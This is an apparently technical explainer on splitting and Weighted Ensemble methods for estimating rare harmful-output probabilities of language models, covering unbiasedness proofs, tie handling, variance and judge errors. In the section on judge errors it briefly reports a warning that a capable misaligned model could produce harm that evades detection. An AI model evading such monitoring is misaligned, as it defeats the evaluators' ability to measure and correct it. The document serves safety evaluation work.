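*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* proves that copying and redrawing is enough to keep the estimate unbiased for Markov chains, which are processes that unfold in steps, with each next state depending only on the current one. A chatbot's answer is a Markov chain if the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far.

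Each particle is a finished path, and its place in the ranking depends on the highest score it reached along the way. The algorithm sets $L$ at the $k$-th lowest of these maxima and retires every path whose maximum is at or below $L$. Let $K$ be the number it retires, which is at least $k$ and can be more if there are ties. For each retired path, it picks a survivor at random, copies it up to the moment when its score first exceeded $L$, and simulates a new continuation from there. If the run takes $J$ rounds, the estimate is

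$$\hat{p} = \frac{N - K_1}{N} \times \frac{N - K_2}{N} \times \cdots \times \frac{N - K_J}{N} \times C,$$

where $C$ is again the fraction of the final paths that fail. This last factor allows for paths that pass the top level without failing. In one run that the paper plots, all 20 paths passed it but only 6 failed, so $C$ was 6/20.

The proof keeps track of a running estimate too, but it has to be more careful about what the algorithm already knows. Take a finished answer and cover up everything after the token at which its score first exceeded $L$. Given the visible part, the model would go on to fail with some probability $u$. (If the score never exceeded $L$, the whole answer is visible, and $u$ is 0 because every failure has to pass the top level.) Each particle has a weight, which is $1/N$ at the start. Let $M$ be the sum over all particles of weight times $u$. Three things happen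 to $M$ in a round:

- **Copying.** There are $N - K$ survivors, and each ends up as $N/(N-K)$ particles on average, including itself. The algorithm multiplies their weights by $(N-K)/N$, so the average of $M$ stays the same.
- **Redrawing.** A copy has the same visible part as its parent, so it has the same $u$.
- **Raising the level.** A higher level uncovers more of each answer, and $u$ goes up or down. On average it doesn't change, since the probability of failing after twelve tokens is the average of the probabilities after thirteen.

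A quantity like $M$, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is called a martingale. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are the usual example. The third step is difficult because the algorithm uses the answers to pick the new level. Doob's optional stopping theorem addresses this difficulty by showing that a gambler can't change the average winnings of a fair game by choosing when to quit, as long as the winnings stay within bounds and each decision uses only the rounds played so far. A gambler who could see future rounds could raise the average by quitting when the winnings were highest.

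In the splitting proof, the level takes the place of time. Suppose we raise a threshold $z$ from the old level and uncover each answer only up to the point where its score first exceeds $z$. The new level must be a *stopping level*, meaning that we can tell from the uncovered parts alone whether it is at or below $z$. The $k$-th lowest maximum score qualifies because it is at or below $z$ exactly when at least $k$ answers have ended without exceeding $z$, which we can check without uncovering more of the others. Half of the highest maximum and the mean of the maxima don't qualify, because both depend on how high scores climb after they pass $z$.

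Doob's theorem is needed again because the number of rounds is also random. The decision to stop depends only on the current level, so $M$ has the same average at the end as at the start, and the average estimate is $p$.

The theorem requires that the levels be stopping levels that never go down, and that decisions about copying and stopping use only the visible parts. An answer redrawn from $L$ and uncovered up to a higher level $L'$ must have the same distribution from there on as one redrawn from $L'$. The distribution of the redrawn path must also be right-continuous in the level, which is why the algorithm cuts a path where the score is strictly above $L$. Finally, the run must end with probability 1, and either the number of rounds must have a fixed maximum or the weights of all particles, including the retired ones, must always add up to 1. The algorithm above meets all of these conditions.

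Under these conditions, the estimate is unbiased for any score function that puts every failure above the top level, any number of particles and any $k$ from 1 to $N - 1$. Without introducing bias, the algorithm can also compute the level from a random subset of the particles to avoid sorting them all. It can make extra copies of particles in a region it has explored too little, provided it corrects their weights. It can use a score that depends on the whole path so far, such as the path's length. The same weights also give unbiased estimates of the probabilities of narrower events, such as one particular type of failure.

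The user has to meet three requirements. First, each copy needs fresh randomness from the cut onwards. Software that reuses a random seed could reproduce the parent's continuation, so the copy would add nothing new. Second, the score may depend only on the path so far, because otherwise the algorithm would use later parts of the path to choose where to cut. Third, ties must be handled correctly.

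### Ties

Ties between particles' maximum scores can ruin the estimate, and the algorithm itself produces them even when the score is continuous. Suppose a survivor's score jumps above the level and peaks there. Every copy of that survivor includes the jump, because the path is cut just after it. If the copy's new continuation stays lower, the copy has exactly the same maximum as its parent. After several rounds, many particles can share one maximum. If all of them do and none has passed the top level, the run ends with an estimate of zero.

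The correct rule is to retire every particle at or below the level. If three particles out of 100 tie for the lowest score and $k$ is 1, the algorithm retires all three and multiplies the estimate by 0.97.

To find out how much this matters, the paper ran two incorrect versions on a random walk that drifts downwards. The walk starts at 1, and the question is how often it rises above 1.9 before it falls below 0.1. One incorrect version always retires exactly $k$ paths, even if others are tied with them. The other does the same, and also copies paths that are tied at the level, cutting them where they first equal it. With 100 particles, $k = 1$ and six million runs for the correct version, the averages were:

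| Version | True value about $3.60 \times 10^{-4}$ | True value about $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | $3.597 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.205 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Retires exactly $k$ | $1.74 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.40 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Retires exactly $k$, copies tied paths | $3.257 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.05 \times 10^{-11}$ |

The correct version agreed with direct sampling, which used 600 million draws, in the easier problem. In the harder one, the worst version's estimate was too low by a factor of about 86. The correct version gave nearly the same averages with 10 to 200 particles and with $k$ between 1 and 20.

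The paper attributes the low values to extra rounds, each of which multiplies the estimate by another 0.99. That makes sense for the version that copies tied paths, since a copy can end up with the same maximum again, and then the level doesn't rise. The explanation is less clear for the version that retires tied paths one at a time. Retiring three this way multiplies the estimate by $0.99^3 \approx 0.9703$ instead of 0.97, which alone would make the estimate slightly too high. The description of that version doesn't seem to explain such a large downward bias, so the figure is better read as a warning about implementation than as a measure of the bias caused by one specific mistake.

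The random walk's steps were made large on purpose so that ties would be frequent. With smaller steps, exact ties become rare, so the bias disappears. This fix isn't available for text, because an answer can't grow by less than a token. Many scores for text also take only a few values. A judge that grades in steps of 0.25 can give only five different scores, so ties would occur in almost every round.

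The paper also describes a variant that avoids ties by redrawing the jump over the level as well, until it lands above the level. This works if two such draws never have the same score. With a finite vocabulary, two copies can draw the same token, so a language model would still produce ties, and the algorithm would still have to retire the tied copies together.

### Prompts and Markov chain moves

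The theorem doesn't cover the standard way of splitting on whole prompts, where the algorithm refreshes copies with Markov chain moves. Computing a prompt's score uses the whole prompt, so there is no unused randomness left to redraw. Bréhier and colleagues note that such moves introduce a bias, which vanishes as the number of moves per round goes to infinity.

Two particles are enough to produce this bias. Let the score be uniform between 0 and 1, so that its distribution above any level is also uniform. In each round, the algorithm discards the lower particle, makes two copies of the survivor and tosses a coin for each copy. If the coin lands heads, the copy stays where it is. If it lands tails, the copy is reflected about the midpoint between the level and 1. This move leaves the uniform distribution unchanged, which the fixed-level proof requires.

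The first level does no harm, because it comes from two independent draws. Now measure positions as fractions of the distance from that level to 1, and suppose the failures fill the top fraction $q$, which is less than half. To be unbiased, the rest of the run must average $q$. The two coins decide what happens:

- With probability 1/2 they agree, and both copies land in the same place. They both fail with probability $q$. Otherwise they tie and die together. The average is $q$.
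- With probability 1/2 they differ, and the copies are mirror images. The lower one is at some $m$ between 0 and 1/2, and the survivor is at $1 - m$. The algorithm multiplies by 1/2 and makes two copies of the survivor, each of which ends up at $1 - m$ or at its mirror image, $2m$. The position $1 - m$ is a failure with probability $2q$, and $2m$ is a failure with probability $q$. On average $3q/2$ of the copies fail, and the factor of 1/2 turns this into $3q/4$.

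The overall average is $7q/8$. If the run stops after these two levels and counts the failures, its estimate of a small probability is about 12.5% too low on average. With levels fixed in advance, the same moves would give an unbiased estimate.

The bias arises because copies of one survivor are related, and the lower of two related particles tends to be in a different place from the lower of two independent ones. The bias is much smaller with more particles and better moves.

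### The particle at the threshold

Subset simulation can also be biased, even with perfect draws, if the factor it multiplies by doesn't match how it sets the level. Suppose the algorithm keeps 100 of 1,000 particles in each round. Multiplying by 0.1 is correct if the level is the highest score it discards, but not if the level is the lowest score it keeps.

The size of the error follows from the distribution of $B$, the share of the remaining probability above the level. Salomone, South and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased and Consistent Nested Sampling via Sequential Monte Carlo*, give this distribution for a related method called nested sampling. If the level is at the $K$-th lowest of $N$ independent draws, $1 - B$ has a Beta$(K, N + 1 - K)$ distribution. From this one can work out two averages:

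$$\mathbb{E}[B] = 1 - \frac{K}{N+1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{B}\right] = \frac{N}{N-K}.$$

Suppose the failure probability is such that the run practically always takes $J$ rounds. After them, a draw above the last level fails with probability $p/(B_1 B_2 \cdots B_J)$, and this is also the average of the final fraction $C$. If each round multiplies the estimate by $c$, the average estimate is therefore

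$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}] = p \left( c \times \frac{N}{N-K} \right)^{J}.$$

It is unbiased only if $c = (N-K)/N$, the fraction of particles *strictly above* the level. The particle that sets the level doesn't count as a survivor. For $p = 3 \times 10^{-6}$ and 1,000 particles, with about 100 kept per round, there are five rounds, and the conventions compare as follows:

| Level | Factor per round | Average error |
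|---|---|---|
| Highest discarded score | 100/1000 | none |
| Highest discarded score | 101/1001 (the average of $B$) | 4.6% too high |
| Lowest surviving score | 100/1000 | 5.2% too high |
| Lowest surviving score | 99/1000 | none |

If the algorithm keeps a fraction $p_0$ of the particles, the bias is about $J/(p_0 N)$ when it counts the particle at the threshold as a survivor, and about $J(1-p_0)/(p_0 N)$ when it uses the average of $B$. Both biases are of order $1/N$, so doubling the number of particles halves them.

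A bias of 5% is small compared with the random error of a single run, which would be about 22% here even with ideal draws. But evaluators often average many runs, and averaging 100 runs reduces the random error to about 2% while the bias stays at 5%.

Markov chain moves add the bias from shared ancestry, which correct counting doesn't remove. This bias should also be of order $1/N$, because the levels miss their ideal positions by about $1/\sqrt{N}$ and misses in the two directions largely cancel, leaving a bias that depends on the square of the miss. The constant factor depends on the moves and can be large if they are slow.

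### What happens with very many particles

Cérou and Guyader analysed adaptive levels with Markov chain moves as $N$ grows. They prove that each level converges to the ideal quantile and that the run takes the right number of rounds once $N$ is large enough. The estimate is therefore consistent, meaning that it converges to the true probability. They also prove a central limit theorem, in which the error multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$ approaches a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same variance as for fixed levels in the ideal positions. In the limit, finding the levels during the run does not reduce accuracy and adds only the time it takes to sort the particles.

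Their proof assumes that the particles are vectors of real numbers, that the score has a continuous, positive density around each level, and that the score and the moves meet some smoothness conditions. Prompts are sequences of tokens, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them, although it is reasonable to hope for similar behaviour if the score takes very many values.

In *On the Convergence of Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo Methods*, Beskos, Jasra and colleagues (2013) proved similar results for algorithms that tune their moves or weights to the current particles. A typical example is an algorithm that sets the size of its random moves based on how widely the particles are spread. If each possible setting of the moves leads to the correct next distribution, the limiting variance is the same as if the user had known the ideal setting from the start. The paper also covers tempering,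 where the algorithm moves gradually from an easy distribution to a hard one and uses the particles' weights to choose the size of each step.

These proofs assume that every weight is positive and changes smoothly with the quantity being tuned. In splitting, a particle's weight jumps from 1 to 0 when the level passes its score. Cérou and Guyader say this is why the earlier results don't apply to hard thresholds and why they had to use different techniques. The results of Beskos and colleagues are more relevant to splitting with gradual weights.

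All of these theorems describe what happens as $N$ goes to infinity. An evaluator limited to 200 particles, each requiring several calls to a language model, can't tell from the theorems how large the bias is.

### Running twice

There is a simple way to get exact unbiasedness back. First run the adaptive algorithm as a pilot and write down the levels it found. Then throw away its particles, draw new ones from the reference distribution, and run ordinary splitting with the recorded levels. From the second run's point of view these levels are fixed, so the fixed-level proof applies. If $\hat{p}_2$ is the second run's estimate, then

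$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}_2 \mid \text{pilot}] = p \quad \text{for every possible pilot, and so} \quad \mathbb{E}[\hat{p}_2] = p.$$

The second run's estimate is unbiased even if the pilot's estimate is biased. If the pilot happens to place the levels badly, the second run's estimate will vary more.

The idea has precedents. Hodgson and colleagues describe a method that Lagnoux-Renaudie published in 2009, in which one set of particles determines how many copies to make at each level and a second set estimates the probability. Salomone and colleagues recommend tuning Markov chain moves in a pilot run.

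The second run must not change anything the pilot set: the levels, the size and number of the moves, or any adjustment to the score function. If it adapted the size of its moves to its own particles, the proof would no longer apply. The top level must remain the point at which the judge counts an output as a failure, whatever scores the pilot reached.

The pilot takes extra compute, but it can be smaller than the main run because the levels don't need to be precise, and one pilot can set the levels for many main runs. Averaging the pilot's estimate with the final one would make use of some of that compute, but it would also bring back part of the bias. The evaluator also has to decide beforehand how many main runs to do, and must not repeat one because its estimate differed from the pilot's.

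When answers are generated token by token, the estimate is unbiased even with adaptive levels, so a separate pilot run isn't needed to set them. A pilot is still useful for improving the score function. The theorem allows any score function, provided it stays the same throughout a run, so an evaluator can look at where answers got stuck in the pilot and choose a better function for the next run.

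## How far off can an unbiased estimate be?

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many runs, but an evaluator may have only a few. The likely error of a single run depends on the estimate's variance and on whether that variance comes from many small errors or a few very large ones.

### The best case

Suppose the levels are fixed and the $N$ particles at each level are independent draws from the correct distribution. Each fraction $\hat{p}_k$ is then a direct-sampling estimate of $p_k$, and its relative variance (the square of its relative error) is $(1-p_k)/(Np_k)$. The fractions are independent, so the average of the squared product is the product of the average squares, and

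$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{p})}{p^2} = \prod_{k=1}^{m}\left(1 + \frac{1-p_k}{Np_k}\right) - 1 \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1-p_k}{Np_k},$$

where the approximation is good if the sum is small. For $p = 10^{-6}$, six levels with factors of 0.1 and $N = 1{,}000$, each term is 0.009. The sum is 0.054, so the relative error is about 23%.

For adaptive splitting that replaces one particle at a time, the number of rounds $J$ has a Poisson distribution with mean $-N \log p$ in the ideal case, and the estimate is $(1-1/N)^J$. The earlier formula $\mathbb{E}[c^J] = p^{N(1-c)}$ also gives the average of the square, if we set $c = (1-1/N)^2$. The result is $p^{2-1/N}$, and therefore

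$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{p})}{p^2} = p^{-1/N} - 1 \approx \frac{-\log p}{N}.$$

With the same $p$ and $N$, this is 0.0139, which means a relative error of about 12%.

| Method | Draws | Relative error | Direct sampling with as many draws | Draws that direct sampling needs for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed levels | 6,000 | 23% | 1,290% | 18 million |
| One at a time, adaptive | about 14,800 | 12% | 820% | 72 million |

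Part of the adaptive run's advantage comes from its extra draws. An evaluator who used 14,800 draws for fixed-level runs and averaged their estimates would get a relative error of about 15%.

Bréhier and colleagues show that, with many particles, the number of draws needed for a given relative error is proportional to $(\log p)^2 - \log p$. Lowering $p$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$ roughly doubles this number, but it multiplies the number of draws needed for direct sampling by a thousand.

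### Shared ancestors and poor scores

In a real run, the particles are copies of a few survivors, and copies of the same survivor tend to have the same outcome. Cérou and Guyader show that, with many particles, the variance is the sum above plus an extra term for each level. The extra terms measure how much the chance of eventual failure still varies between particles. They are zero if refreshing makes every copy independent of its parent.

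When a model generates an answer token by token, a copy always keeps its parent's opening, so it can't become independent. The variance then depends heavily on the score function. The ideal score of a partial answer is the probability that it will end in failure, given everything seen so far:

$$\psi(x_1, \ldots, x_t) = P(\text{failure} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t).$$

In molecular dynamics this is the committor function, and Liu and colleagues call it the prefix value function. If particles that have just reached a level all have the same $\psi$, it doesn't matter which ones the algorithm copies. With a poor score, some are far more likely to fail than others, and the algorithm may discard those.

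*On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Delyon and colleagues, 2018) gives the range of the estimator's variance for continuous processes with many particles. The variance is smallest with the ideal score, at $-p^2 \log p / N$, the same as with independent redraws, and with the worst possible score it is at most $2p(1-p)/N$, twice the variance of direct sampling with $N$ draws. For $p = 10^{-6}$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the relative error can therefore be between 12% and about 4,500%.

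Text doesn't change continuously, so this upper limit need not apply to language models. Liu and colleagues sort partial answers into groups at checkpoints and give each group about the same number of continuations. They prove that, with many samples, this method beats direct sampling exactly when its variance per sample is below $p(1-p)$. In one test on a small story-writing model with a failure probability of about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$, random groups would have needed five to six times as many samples as direct sampling for the same accuracy. Grouping by the judge's score for the unfinished text was also worse than direct sampling, by a factor of about 2.6. The judge's score measures harm already in the text, and the first few tokens of a harmful answer often look harmless.

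Nobody can compute the ideal score $\psi$ in practice, since its value before the first token is $p$ itself. But a useful score doesn't have to equal $\psi$. Any increasing function of $\psi$ would rank the particles identically, and Liu and colleagues note that a score only has to separate partial answers with different chances of becoming harmful.

To see how a poor score causes errors, suppose a model can give dangerous instructions in two ways. It gives them directly with probability $10^{-7}$, and with probability $9 \times 10^{-7}$ it starts an innocent-looking story in which a character recites them near the end. If the score measures how harmful the text looks so far, unfinished stories score lowest, and the algorithm discards nearly all of them. In most runs, only the direct route appears, and the estimate is about $10^{-7}$. Rarely, a story turns harmful before the algorithm discards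 it. Its score then jumps from the bottom to the top while every particle still has a large weight, so that run's estimate is far above $10^{-6}$. These rare runs raise the average estimate to the true probability, $10^{-6}$.

### Apparent bias

An estimator that returns 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and $100p$ in the other is unbiased, yet nearly every run understates the risk. Direct sampling with too few draws has the same problem. An evaluator who makes ten runs of this estimator has a 90% chance of seeing only zeros.

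Estimates of zero at least make people suspicious. An estimator that returns $p/2$ in 99 runs out of 100 and $50.5p$ in the other is also unbiased, but ten runs of it will usually all return the same answer, which is half the true value.

*Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) describes it as well known that unbiased estimates of rare events typically come out too low, while rare overestimates make up much of the variance. Specialists call this pattern apparent bias.

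A mild form of this occurs even with independent redraws. According to *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, the ratio $\hat{p}/p$ in the ideal one-at-a-time case approaches a log-normal distribution as $N$ grows and the event becomes rarer. The median estimate is then about $p\,e^{-\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma^2 = -\log p/N$. For $p = 10^{-6}$, the median is less than 1% too low with 1,000 particles but about half of $p$ with ten.

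### Two channels

The same paper studied apparent bias in a simulation where the two routes to the rare event are easy to see. A point moves at random in a two-dimensional landscape with two deep valleys, joined by an upper and a lower channel. It starts near the centre of the left valley, and the rare event is reaching the centre of the right valley before the centre of the left. The probability of this was roughly between $6 \times 10^{-11}$ and $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at the three temperatures tested. Each run used 100 particles and replaced at least one per round.

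The paper compares three scores: distance from the left valley's centre, closeness to the right valley's centre, and horizontal position. The theorem guarantees that the estimate is unbiased with any of them. But with too few runs, the 95% confidence intervals for different scores didn't overlap, which could make a user think the algorithm was biased. With millions of runs they did overlap, though at a still lower temperature even six million runs weren't enough.

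Sorting the runs by channel explains the disagreement. At the highest of the three temperatures, two million runs with each score gave these results:

| | Distance from the left valley | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an estimate of zero | 19% | 1% |
| Share of nonzero runs that used only the upper channel | 45% | 0.08% |
| Average estimate of those runs | $2.7 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
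| Average estimate of runs that used only the lower channel | $2.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-10}$ |

With horizontal position as the score, fewer than one run in a thousand contributed over three quarters of the average estimate. An evaluator who made 100 runs would have about a 92% chance of missing all of these. In that case, the expected estimate would be about $5.5 \times 10^{-10}$, roughly a third of the true value, which is $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$ as estimated with the better score. The better score also produced many more zeros, so a low rate of zeros doesn't show that a score is good.

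A second landscape helped to separate the effect of multiple routes from the effect of a small probability. All the scores performed similarly when the landscape had only one route, even for probabilities too small for direct sampling. With two routes, horizontal position did much worse than the other scores because it treated the routes differently. A good score should keep the relative likelihood of the routes about the same from level to level. Language models can probably reach a harmful answer by far more than two routes, so this problem is likely to matter for them too.

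The paper's main practical advice is to repeat the estimate with several scores and different numbers of particles, and to keep adding runs until the intervals overlap. If they don't overlap, there have been too few runs or the code is wrong. Overlap is weaker evidence, since all the scores may miss the same route. Stopping once the intervals overlap makes the number of runs depend on the results, so the final average is no longer exactly unbiased. An evaluator can avoid this by using the comparison as a pilot and then computing the final average from a fixed number of new runs.

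### Logarithms of estimates

People often plot small probabilities on a logarithmic scale, but the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is itself biased downwards. If two runs return $0.5p$ and $1.5p$, their average is $p$. The average of their logarithms is $\log p + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 0.75$, which is the logarithm of $0.87p$. The logarithm curves downwards, so an underestimate lowers it by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. In general, Jensen's inequality gives

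$$\mathbb{E}[\log \hat{p}] \le \log \mathbb{E}[\hat{p}] = \log p,$$

with equality only if the estimate never varies. If the relative error $r$ is small, the shortfall is about $r^2/2$, which is negligible at 12%. If a run can return zero, the average logarithm is minus infinity.

Removing the bias from an estimate of $\log p$ makes the corresponding estimate of $p$ biased. Bréhier and colleagues point out that $J/N$ is an unbiased estimate of $-\log p$ in the ideal one-at-a-time case. But converting it back to a probability, as $e^{-J/N}$, gives an estimate that is too high on average, by a factor of nearly two for $p = 10^{-6}$ and ten particles. To estimate the failure probability itself, an evaluator should average the probability estimates from the runs before taking the logarithm.

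Comparisons between methods have the same problem. When Angell and colleagues compared estimates on a log scale, they left out requests whose reference estimate was zero and raised any estimate below $10^{-6}$ to that value. This makes the comparison possible, but the choice of floor determines how large the error from a zero estimate appears. If the reference value is $10^{-3}$, a zero estimate counts as three orders of magnitude too low with this floor, but would count as six with a floor of $10^{-9}$.

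### Intervals from repeated runs

The particles in a single run can't provide a reliable error estimate. If 40 of the last 100 particles fail, the formula for independent draws gives this fraction a relative error of 12%, but all 100 may descend from two or three ancestors. In one run plotted in the *Unbiasedness* paper, 20 final particles came from two ancestors. In the two-channel experiment, at most 3% of the successful runs reached the target through both channels, so a run's 100 particles together provided little more than one observation of which channel is more likely.

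Separate runs with fresh random draws are independent. For $M$ runs with mean estimate $\bar{p}$ and standard deviation $s$, including any zeros, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\bar{p} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{M}},$$

where $t$ is about 2.26 for ten runs and falls to 1.96 for many.

Dividing the particles among several runs doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. In the ideal case with $p = 10^{-6}$, one run of 1,000 particles has a relative error of 11.8%, and the average of ten runs of 100 has 12.2%. With a hundred runs of ten, the error rises to 17%. The *Unbiasedness* paper also recommends many small runs over a few large ones, since computers can do them in parallel. But the runs shouldn't be too small, because a rare route is more likely to die out in a small run.

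The interval assumes that $\bar{p}$ is approximately normal, which requires that no small group of runs dominates the average. A simple check is to remove the largest estimates and see how far the average falls. At the lowest of the three temperatures in the two-channel experiment, removing the top 1,000 of six million runs cut the average estimate for horizontal position from $6.5 \times 10^{-11}$ to $1.0 \times 10^{-11}$. A lower limit below zero is another warning sign.

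A single run's estimate can also be approximately normal if the run has enough particles. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2018), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, prove this for independent redraws, but they don't know how fast the distribution approaches a normal one and say the speed may depend on $p$. Cérou, Delyon and colleagues prove a similar result for copying and redrawing in continuous processes. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation* adds that, in practice, approximate normality requires a score good enough for runs to find the most likely paths consistently.

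In the ideal one-at-a-time case, $J$ has a Poisson distribution, so a single run gives an approximate 95% interval of $J/N \pm 1.96\sqrt{J}/N$ for $-\log p$. With 1,000 particles and 13,816 rounds, the interval for $p$ is $0.79 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.26 \times 10^{-6}$. This interval is too narrow for a real run because it ignores shared ancestry.

If every run returns zero, the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, which is wrong. The initial particles are $MN$ independent draws, so if none of them failed, the rule for direct sampling still gives a valid 95% upper bound of $3/(MN)$. This is no better than direct sampling would have done with those draws.

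Unbiasedness guarantees a lower bound without any assumption about the score or the number of particles. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches 20 times its average with probability at most 1/20, so $\hat{p}/20$ is a 95% lower bound on $p$. Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough usually needs an upper bound, but unbiasedness alone gives no useful one, because an unbiased estimator can return zero almost every time.

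### When the judge is wrong

Like direct sampling, splitting estimates how often the judge flags an output. If the judge catches a share $s$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless outputs, it flags an output with probability

$$p_{\text{judge}} = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

In the first section's example ($p = 10^{-6}$, $s = 1$ and $f = 10^{-5}$), an unbiased estimator averages $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 11 times the true failure probability.

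Splitting will also accumulate the judge's false positives. It copies whatever scores highly, and if the score comes from the judge, this includes harmless text that resembles what the judge flags. A run may end with 100 flagged outputs that are all variations on one false positive.

Subtracting the false alarms afterwards is rarely practical. Measuring $f = 10^{-5}$ with a relative error of 10% would require running the judge on about ten million outputs known to be harmless. The error in $f$ would still be $10^{-6}$, as large as the probability being estimated.

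It is better to have people, or a more careful judge, check the flagged outputs. If the estimator meets the conditions of the unbiasedness theorem for narrower events, the total weight of the confirmed failures is an unbiased estimate of how often an output is both flagged by the first judge and a real failure. If reviewers confirmed a tenth of the flagged weight in a run with an estimate of $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, the corrected estimate would be $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$. Reviewers should check outputs from many independent runs, because outputs from the same run may share an ancestor and therefore a mistake.

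Reviewing flagged outputs can't recover failures the judge misses. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection. If the judge misses half of all real failures, even a perfect review of the flagged outputs leaves the estimate at half the true value.

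## How is splitting applied to a model's answers to one prompt?

When the prompt is fixed, all the randomness is in the answer. To split answers, an algorithm copies promising partial answers and samples a continuation of each copy from the model's own probabilities. This is easy with language models because they generate one token at a time.

### Partial answers as a Markov chain

An answer is a Markov chain if the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, because the probabilities of the next token depend only on that text. This is true even if the first token still affects the thousandth, since the state includes the first token. Restarting the model from a copied opening therefore draws the rest of the answer from exactly the right distribution, so splitting doesn't need Markov chain Monte Carlo moves. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* does use Markov chain Monte Carlo,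 to find children's stories with unusual properties such as extreme readability scores.

The state must include everything that can affect later tokens. If a model writes hidden reasoning before its answer, the state includes that reasoning and the results of any web searches the model runs. An evaluator who sees only the final answer can't restart such a model partway through. Restarting is also impossible through a commercial service that doesn't let users supply the beginning of the answer.

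### Weighted Ensemble

Huber and Kim invented Weighted Ensemble in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Liu and colleagues applied it to language models in October 2026. It copies partial answers at fixed positions in the text, called checkpoints, instead of waiting for a score to pass a level. It also keeps some of the unpromising answers and gives them larger weights. It goes like this:

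1. Start with $N$ empty answers, each with weight $1/N$.
2. Let the model extend every answer to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the partial answers into groups, or bins, that should have similar chances of ending in failure.
4. Choose how many particles $n_b$ each occupied bin will have next. Every occupied bin gets at least one, and the total is $N$.
5. In each bin, draw $n_b$ partial answers with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Give each copy the weight $W_b/n_b$, where $W_b$ is the bin's total weight.
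6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the answers are complete, but don't resample after the last extension.
7. Add up the weights of the answers that the judge counts as failures.

In the experiments, every occupied bin gets about the same number of particles.

For example, a run might use eight particles and one checkpoint. Seven answers begin with a refusal and one begins with "Sure", so the two bins have weights of 7/8 and 1/8. The algorithm gives each bin four particles, so each refusal now has weight 7/32 and each "Sure" has weight 1/32. If one of the four "Sure" answers is the only harmful one, the estimate is 1/32, or about 0.03. The smallest nonzero estimate from eight direct samples is 1/8. But if the only harmful answer comes from a refusal instead, the splitting estimate is 7/32, or about 0.22.

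Tied scores cause no problems here because the algorithm never ranks the particles. The population can't die out, although a run can still end without a failure and return an estimate of zero.

### Why any bins will do

As before, let $\psi$ be the probability that a partial answer ends in failure. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased by following the sum

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \psi(\text{partial answer } i).$$

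At the start every answer is empty, so $S = p$. At the end $\psi$ is 1 for failures and 0 for all other answers, so $S$ is the estimate. In between, the algorithm changes $S$ in only two ways.

When the model extends an answer, $\psi$ may rise or fall, but its average stays the same, because the model uses its ordinary probabilities. When the algorithm resamples a bin, the bin's average contribution afterwards is

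$$n_b \times \frac{W_b}{n_b} \times \sum_{i \in b} \frac{w_i}{W_b}\, \psi_i = \sum_{i \in b} w_i\, \psi_i,$$

which is what it contributed before. So $S$ is a martingale, like the running estimate in the theorem on adaptive splitting, and its final average is $p$.

Both $n_b$ and $W_b$ cancel. The evaluator can therefore use any bins and any allocation, even ones computed from the current partial answers, as long as they depend only on text the model has already generated. Generating full answers first and then binning their openings by how the answers ended would break this rule.

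Every occupied bin must keep a particle. If an evaluator dropped the refusals in the example to save computation, 7/8 of the weight would be lost, and the estimate would omit any failure that begins with a refusal.

### What the bins do to the variance

With many particles, the variance of the estimate is about $\sigma^2/N$. Liu and colleagues show that

$$\sigma^2 = U_0 + \sum_b \frac{H_b\,\pi_b^2}{\alpha_b},$$

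where the sum covers every bin at every checkpoint before the end of the answer. Here $\pi_b$ is the probability that an ordinary answer is in bin $b$ at that bin's checkpoint, and $\alpha_b$ is the share of particles that the algorithm puts there. $H_b$ is the variance, among ordinary answers in that bin, of the value that $\psi$ will have at the next checkpoint. $U_0$ is the variance of $\psi$ at the first checkpoint, which no choice of bins can change.

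As noted earlier, Weighted Ensemble beats direct sampling when $\sigma^2$ is below $p(1-p)$. The gain,

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma^2},$$

is the number of direct samples that one Weighted Ensemble sample is worth.

Suppose there is one checkpoint, where one partial answer in a hundred has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in failure and the others have none, so $p = 10^{-5}$. If the bins separate the two groups perfectly and each gets half the particles, $\sigma^2$ is about $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ and the gain is about 48. If each bin gets particles in proportion to its probability, the gain is exactly 1. In general, proportional allocation never has lower variance than direct sampling, because the terms for extending the answers add up to $p(1-p)$ and resampling can only add noise.

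Bins that carry no information can make the estimate worse. If a bin is split at random into parts with 10% and 90% of its probability, and both parts get the same number of particles, that checkpoint's contribution to the variance rises by 64%. Even when bins carry some information, doubling their number at a checkpoint under equal allocation helps only if it cuts that checkpoint's sum of $H_b\,\pi_b^2$ by more than half. The best allocation is proportional to $\pi_b\sqrt{H_b}$, but nobody knows $H_b$ in advance.

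The variance formula assumes that the bins are fixed before the run. The most successful bins in the experiments were computed from the current particles, so the formula is only approximate for them. The proof of unbiasedness doesn't depend on this assumption.

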